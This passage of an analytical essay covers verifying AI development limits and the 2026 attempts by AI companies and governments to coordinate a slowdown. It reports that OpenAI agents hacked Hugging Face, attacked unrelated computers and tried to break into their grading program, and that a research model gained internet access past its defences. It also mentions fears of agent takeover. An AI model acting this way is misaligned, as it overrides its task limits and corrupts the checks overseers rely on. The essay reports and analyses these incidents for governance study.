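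That goes too far for now, because it is unclear whether distributed training can keep up with the most advanced models. Inspectors who tracked the chips would also notice if they went missing, however many buildings the developer divided them among. If developers could do the same work on thousands of ordinary consumer devices, counting AI chips would no longer help much. Spies and whistleblowers might still expose such a project, because it would probably involve many accomplices.

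Models that anyone can already download are a more immediate problem. Adapting one for a new purpose typically takes less than 1 per cent of the computing power used to train it. For a model trained with 10²⁶ operations, that is at most about 320 chips running for 90 days, well below the thousands these checks are designed to detect.

Developers can also improve AI without a large training run, by letting a model spend longer on each question or by training a small model to imitate a large one. Baker and colleagues propose checking large-scale use as well as training, which would cover a company that runs a model for millions of customers. A small group using a dangerous model on a few hundred chips would escape most of these checks.

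Even good detection achieves little if nobody acts on it. Baker and colleagues list possible responses, from sanctions and export controls to cyberattacks and military strikes, and hope that the threat alone would be enough to deter cheating. Finke assumes that members could not switch off one another's chips, so the main penalty for cheating would be a damaged reputation. A remote switch would be a stronger deterrent, but few countries would accept chips that a foreign government could disable. Requiring several governments to approve each shutdown might make the switch more acceptable, but it would also slow shutdowns.

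Daley adds that how much uncertainty a government should accept is not a question instruments can answer. The 1963 disagreement over whether to allow three or seven inspections was partly about this. Opponents of a full test ban also pointed out that a country could muffle an explosion by setting it off in a large underground cavity. This was possible but difficult, and people disagreed about how much it mattered. Opponents of an AI agreement could similarly treat every imaginable way of hiding a training run as proof that verification is impossible.

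More powerful monitoring might not end such disputes. An AI system that can detect a secret training run from electricity and network records may also be able to work out a laboratory's plans from them. Governments might then share less data, which would make it harder to tell whether they were complying.

### Warning instead of limits

States could already check some simple claims. Satellite images and electricity records can show whether a known chip factory has shut down, and inspectors can count the chips in a declared data centre. It is easier to verify that a machine is off than that it is doing only what the rules allow. No state could yet be confident that a determined rival's working data centres were training only permitted models.

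Inspectors also could not certify that a model was aligned, even with a perfect record of its training. Fujimoto and Benz point out that nuclear inspectors can take physical measurements, but AI has no equivalent that would detect harmful behaviour before it happens. An agreement could give researchers more time to work on alignment, but if it required AI to be aligned, inspectors could not yet reliably check compliance.

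Daley considers a less ambitious bargain, in which the United States and China would tell each other in advance about any training run above a certain size and let the other monitor it. Neither country would have to stop, but both would be less likely to face a sudden breakthrough or to start an expensive emergency programme because of a false rumour. Fujimoto and Benz also discuss confidence-building measures, under which countries share information about military AI without limiting it.

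Reciprocal warning would make sense only if neither side expected a small lead to bring lasting dominance, because a state that expected this would have a strong reason to hide its best project. Warning could also make a race worse by revealing that a rival was close behind. It would give alignment research more time only if somebody slowed down in response.

The bargain would still need many of the provisions of a stricter agreement. Laboratories and cloud companies would have to keep records that they could not secretly change. A jointly run technical body would compare these records with chip counts and ask to visit a site if something looked wrong. The two governments would have to agree beforehand on what counted as a serious breach and what the consequences would be. Each government would also need to see exactly what information the other was collecting and how long the other would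 keep it.

Scientists from both countries could begin testing such a system before their governments agree to use it. An international group of experts did this with methods for detecting nuclear tests, which later became part of the verification system for the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty. That work took two decades. Daley wants much shorter rounds of testing for AI, and checks during a model's training, because a report that arrives after the developer has finished and copied the model is too late to serve as a warning.

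## How far have AI companies and governments coordinated so far?

In an open letter in March 2023, the Future of Life Institute asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. It asked governments to impose a pause if the laboratories would not stop. Tens of thousands of people signed the letter, including Elon Musk. No leading laboratory announced a pause, no government imposed one, and Musk launched his own AI company, xAI, that July.

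The letter's failure is fairly weak evidence that AI companies can't coordinate, because most of them didn't want to stop. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that a pause made little sense in 2023. He says the models of the time could not deceive people or act coherently in the world, so studying them to learn about dangerous AI would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. By September 2026, however, the heads of four leading companies were saying they wanted to slow down, so what they did next is a much better test of whether companies can coordinate.

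### Four rivals ask for a slowdown

Amodei published the essay on 12 September and gave two reasons for a change of mind. The first was that AI models were now doing so much of the work of building their successors that progress had sped up drastically since the summer. The second was that a group of OpenAI's agents had hacked Hugging Face, attacking computers unrelated to their task and trying to break into the program that graded them. Amodei feared that within six to twelve months a more capable but equally misaligned group of agents could take over the whole internet.

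The essay proposes three steps:

1. Each leading company gives outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the pace of progress, with help from their governments.
3. Democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones, above all China.

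Amodei thought the extra time would be useful because researchers can learn a great deal from today's models. He thought another year or two of alignment work before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the danger. This is a mild form of the discovery reading of the thesis, since Amodei says that coordination would improve the odds but doesn't say that alignment is impossible without it.

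The other three leaders agreed within hours, some more firmly than others. Sam Altman of OpenAI also promised to admit evaluators. Musk wrote "Dario is right", according to The Business Times' *Anthropic CEO urges slower AI development as Altman, Musk rally behind call*. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said the direction was correct but the details needed work. Meta did not answer when TheWrap asked for its view.

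None of the four said how much he would slow down, or by when. Only Amodei and Altman made specific promises, and Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026) points out that admitting evaluators lets outsiders see what a company is doing but does not slow it down. The promise to "pace" AI is also so vague that it is nearly impossible to break, so it gives a rival little of the assurance that would make restraint worthwhile in a stag hunt.

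The leaders had other reasons to sound cautious. Shortly before Anthropic sold shares to the public, an analyst told TheWrap that investors were being asked to pay for the company's credibility on safety. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that commercial competition makes the risks worse, but notes that Anthropic was winning the race when its chief executive proposed to slow it. The leading company has the most to gain from a slowdown that keeps every company in its current place. None of this shows that the fear was insincere. Altman put off OpenAI's share sale until 2027, which probably cost the company money and so suggests more sincerity than a social media post would.

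President Trump refused to slow down. He told reporters in Ireland that weekend that critics were raising things that "won't happen" and that whoever won with AI would win. Days later he called fear of AI a "hoax", according to The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?*. China's state-owned *Global Times* also criticized the plan, calling it an attempt to hold back China's AI and preserve American dominance, as quoted in Alberto Romero's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*.

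Beijing had some reason to be suspicious, because Amodei wanted the United States to negotiate with China while still denying it advanced chips. Trump, by contrast, refused because he expected a great deal from winning and very little danger from racing. A state with those beliefs has no reason to pause, even if it trusts its rival completely.

### An agreement that might be illegal

On 18 September, six days after the essay appeared, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, the company that now includes xAI. According to the Associated Press, they claimed that the company leaders' public support for a slowdown amounted to an illegal agreement between competitors. The claim is understandable, since customers would have good reason to complain if rival carmakers agreed to stop improving their engines.

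American antitrust law forbids certain agreements between competitors but generally lets each company hold back for its own reasons. An AI company can therefore lawfully slow down on its own for the sake of safety, but it takes a legal risk if it first asks its rivals whether they will do the same. If the companies are in a stag hunt, where each prefers to slow down as long as the others do, that conversation may be enough for them to coordinate.

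Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust exemption so that companies could discuss safety. Altman did not think the companies had to wait for one, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had reportedly already held quiet talks about a body to coordinate testing of their models. When the US Chamber of Commerce asked antitrust experts about this in November, most opposed a formal exemption but wanted regulators to explain what was allowed.

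Companies probably take much less legal risk by discussing how to test a model than by discussing how fast to improve it. So the law is a real obstacle to the part of Amodei's plan that would gain time, and a smaller obstacle to the rest. It does not explain why no company announced a slower schedule of its own.

### A pause and an accord

In *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), OpenAI says it paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. It now trains its leading models without live internet access, and can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.

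The pause shows that a leading company can stop its most valuable work without waiting for its rivals. But it lasted only eleven days, and OpenAI was mainly protecting itself, since it had a strong reason to find out how a model had got past its defences. The public agreement of 12 September may not have mattered much, because in August OpenAI had already announced a two-week pause in some of its training.

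On 29 September, Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, "super intelligence" being the administration's name for all AI. The companies were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes it as voluntary. Business Standard's *US AI accord* explains its four layers of control:

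- Each company monitors what its models can do and how well aligned they are, during training as well as after release.
- An internal team checks that the monitoring works.
- An outside auditor or evaluator checks it again.
- An independent committee of the company's board receives the reports and makes sure that somebody fixes the problems.

The companies did not agree on a common auditor or testing method, so a company could choose a lenient auditor and still comply. They also did not agree to slow down. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up the terms as pressing ahead, projecting optimism and self-policing.

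The accord still improved on the statements of 12 September because it included Meta, which had not backed Amodei's plan, and it soon had deadlines. On 3 December, Reuters reported that the six companies had agreed to set up their internal teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, and that minimum standards for their internal controls were due by 31 January 2027. Anyone will be able to check whether a company has hired an auditor by the deadline, but not how good the auditor is.

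Even willing companies have found it hard to give outsiders access. Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer on AI, thinks that the laboratories are doing something valuable by admitting evaluators but have not given them the full employee-like access they promised. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* attributes this to the trade secrets that even a well-meaning company has to protect. Arms inspectors face the same difficulty at military bases. If this difficulty is already slowing down evaluators whom Anthropic invited, it will be much worse for inspectors sent by a rival government.

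### What Trump and Xi agreed

Trump was willing to discuss AI with China, although he would not slow its development. During Xi Jinping's visit to Washington in late September, the two governments set up a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and agreed to create a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) quotes the American statement, in which the US government promised another exchange by November. In its own statement, the Chinese government added that AI must stay under human control.

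Such a channel could be useful if AI agents that an American company was testing broke into a Chinese power company's network, much as OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. The Chinese government would have to decide quickly whether it was under attack, and without a channel the US government would have no established way to explain. But a channel works only if both sides know when to use it. An investor quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* asked whether a stolen model or a market crash would count as an "incident", and who would answer at each end.

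Despite the September agreement, Trump told reporters that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes". CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reports that he believed China wanted to stop American progress because the United States was at least a year ahead.

The leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed no major military operation should begin without a human involved. Trump announced that he and Xi were "going to do some joint guardrails" on AI, although he had called the danger a hoax two months earlier. WGCU's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) notes that he gave no details of what the guardrails would be or when anyone would negotiate them.

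The military understanding is also weaker than it sounds. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* points out that no written statement from the talks mentions it, so the main public evidence for it is Bessent's description on television. A commander might satisfy it by approving an AI system's recommendations without reading them. It also concerns how armies use AI, while Amodei is worried about companies racing to build it.

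The US and China kept competing around the time of the summit. Three days before the leaders met, the US Commerce Department tightened its restrictions on China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese customers rent in other countries. Bessent said the agreement on military AI would not affect the competition. According to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*, the Chinese side reported a promise of closer cooperation on AI, but neither side announced a breakthrough.

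### A hotline is not a limit

In War on the Rocks (2026), the political scientist Erica Lonergan calls the dialogue and the channel in the September agreement confidence-building measures, voluntary steps meant to prevent a war that neither side wants. She does not count the agreement as arms control because it restrains neither country's work on AI, leaves the balance of power between them unchanged, and has no means of verification or enforcement.

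A hotline may prevent an accidental war, but it can't resolve a prisoner's dilemma between rivals. Lonergan expects great powers to resist limits on AI because they don't know how much military advantage they would give up and because cheating would be hard to detect.

Confidence-building measures can expand over time, though. Washington and Moscow used their 1963 hotline during the Arab-Israeli wars of 1967 and 1973. In 1987 they added permanent centres for reducing nuclear risks, and in 2013 they extended the centres' work to crises in cyberspace. Barack Obama used the link in October 2016 to warn Vladimir Putin about interference in the American election. But voluntary measures are easy to abandon. Russia stopped sharing information about its armed forces under one such arrangement in 2023, the year after its full-scale invasion of Ukraine.

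This history supports the hopeful view that coordination on AI is beginning as nuclear coordination did, but the timetable is discouraging. The superpowers banned most kinds of nuclear test within weeks of agreeing on the hotline, but they took nine years to limit their long-range missiles and 24 to first agree to cut their arsenals. If AI followed the same schedule, the first limits on the main systems would come in 2035 and the first cuts in 2050, whereas Amodei was worried about the next six to twelve months.

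Amodei's essay describes four levels of agreement with China, from easiest to hardest: a ban on a few obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons; tests before release; a speed limit on AI that improves itself; and a full pause. He compares the speed limit to the SALT agreements, which let each side keep its deterrent. The New Indian Express finds the comparison weak because satellites could count missiles, while a data centre training its own successor looks the same from outside as one answering users' questions. By early December, Washington and Beijing had not announced a specific agreement even at the easiest level.

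Peter Salib, the legal scholar who wrote on nuclear deterrence with Simon Goldstein, has proposed bargaining with China over AI. The United States clearly has something to offer, since Beijing is anxious to stop the tightening of chip controls. But giving China advanced chips in exchange for restraint would increase the computing power that an agreement was supposed to limit. Trade concessions would avoid that problem. In September the two countries agreed on better tariff treatment for $30 billion of goods in each direction, so they can evidently make deals when both expect to gain.

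Britain wants to involve more countries. On 30 November the prime minister, Andy Burnham, said that Britain would use its presidency of the G20 group of large economies in 2027 to seek a "Manchester Compact". His office said it would cover human oversight, the disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. Nobody has yet started deciding what these principles would require. Burnham also indicated that international principles should come before a British law on AI. Waiting for them could delay regulation, because Parliament can regulate companies operating in Britain without other countries' consent.

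### Did anyone slow down?

The best evidence that a company has slowed down is Anthropic's announcement on 30 November that it had delayed training its next model. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) says Anthropic moved the start of pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, from November to January to allow time to protect the model from theft and improve its alignment. The essay still calls a full pause "both infeasible and undesirable". *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that the delay would last at least six weeks, that no security incident had prompted it, and that Anthropic would extend it if necessary.

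Anthropic also moved dozens of technical staff to safety and related work, and was moving more than a hundred others, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026). It planned to try waiting 14 days after training any model that advances the state of the art. During that time, researchers could study the model and use it for safety work, but not to make its successors more capable.

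Anthropic's six-week delay partly counters Infobae's complaint that the company would slow down only if others did. It is also somewhat at odds with Anthropic's argument in July that a developer that paused alone would let the least careful developers set the pace. Anthropic evidently thinks it can survive a delay of six weeks.

Amodei asked Congress to require every leading company to wait 60 to 90 days, much longer than the 14 days Anthropic waits voluntarily. If a company needed 120 days to develop each model's successor and made no progress while waiting, a 14-day wait would reduce the number of new generations by about 10 per cent, and a 90-day wait by about 43 per cent. Anthropic may have chosen the shorter period because the idea is untested. But the gap is also what one would expect if Anthropic were willing to slow down somewhat on its own and much more if its rivals had to do the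 same.

The rest of the industry showed little sign of slowing. Anthropic itself released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 in November. The Bulgarian news site Actualno notes that Anthropic and OpenAI both kept releasing leading models after September, on the grounds that they had promised to slow down rather than stop. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a hostile account of Amodei's proposals.

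Releases are an imperfect measure, because a company may train a model long before releasing it. Some of the models that came out in October were probably far along in development when Amodei wrote his first essay. If the companies started holding back in September, the effect on releases would show up mostly in 2027. So far there are two definite delays, one of eleven days and one of at least six weeks, and no sign that either made a competitor slow down.

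Some critics think that even a successful slowdown would be inadequate. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have introduced a bill to ban superintelligence permanently, and Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) reports that safety experts think Amodei's proposals would not stop the most dangerous advances. As with a slowdown, it is unclear how long a ban in one country could last before somebody elsewhere caught up.

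The leads that Amodei and Trump describe give a rough answer. Amodei says that the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models. The time a group gains by holding back is roughly its lead over the best outsider:

| Who holds back | Time gained before an outsider catches up |
|---|---|
| One leading American company | A few months at most |
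| All leading American companies | 6 to 12 months by Amodei's estimate, 12 to 18 by Trump's |
| Leading American and Chinese companies | Longer, depending on who else can build such models and whether the agreement holds |

Amodei wanted an extra year or two for alignment research. Anthropic's six weeks are about 6 to 12 per cent of that. Two years would almost certainly require China's participation. American companies might gain one year by agreeing among themselves if their lead is as large as Trump believes, or if Chinese developers rely on copying American advances and would slow down too.

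State rivalry therefore does not explain why the American companies have coordinated so little. They could all have delayed their next models by six weeks, as Anthropic did, and still have been well ahead of China. Antitrust law made it risky for them to agree on a delay, and the US government could have required one but did not want to. The United States could remove both obstacles on its own. Anthropic will next decide in January whether to start training or wait again, and by then it will know what its competitors did during the six weeks.
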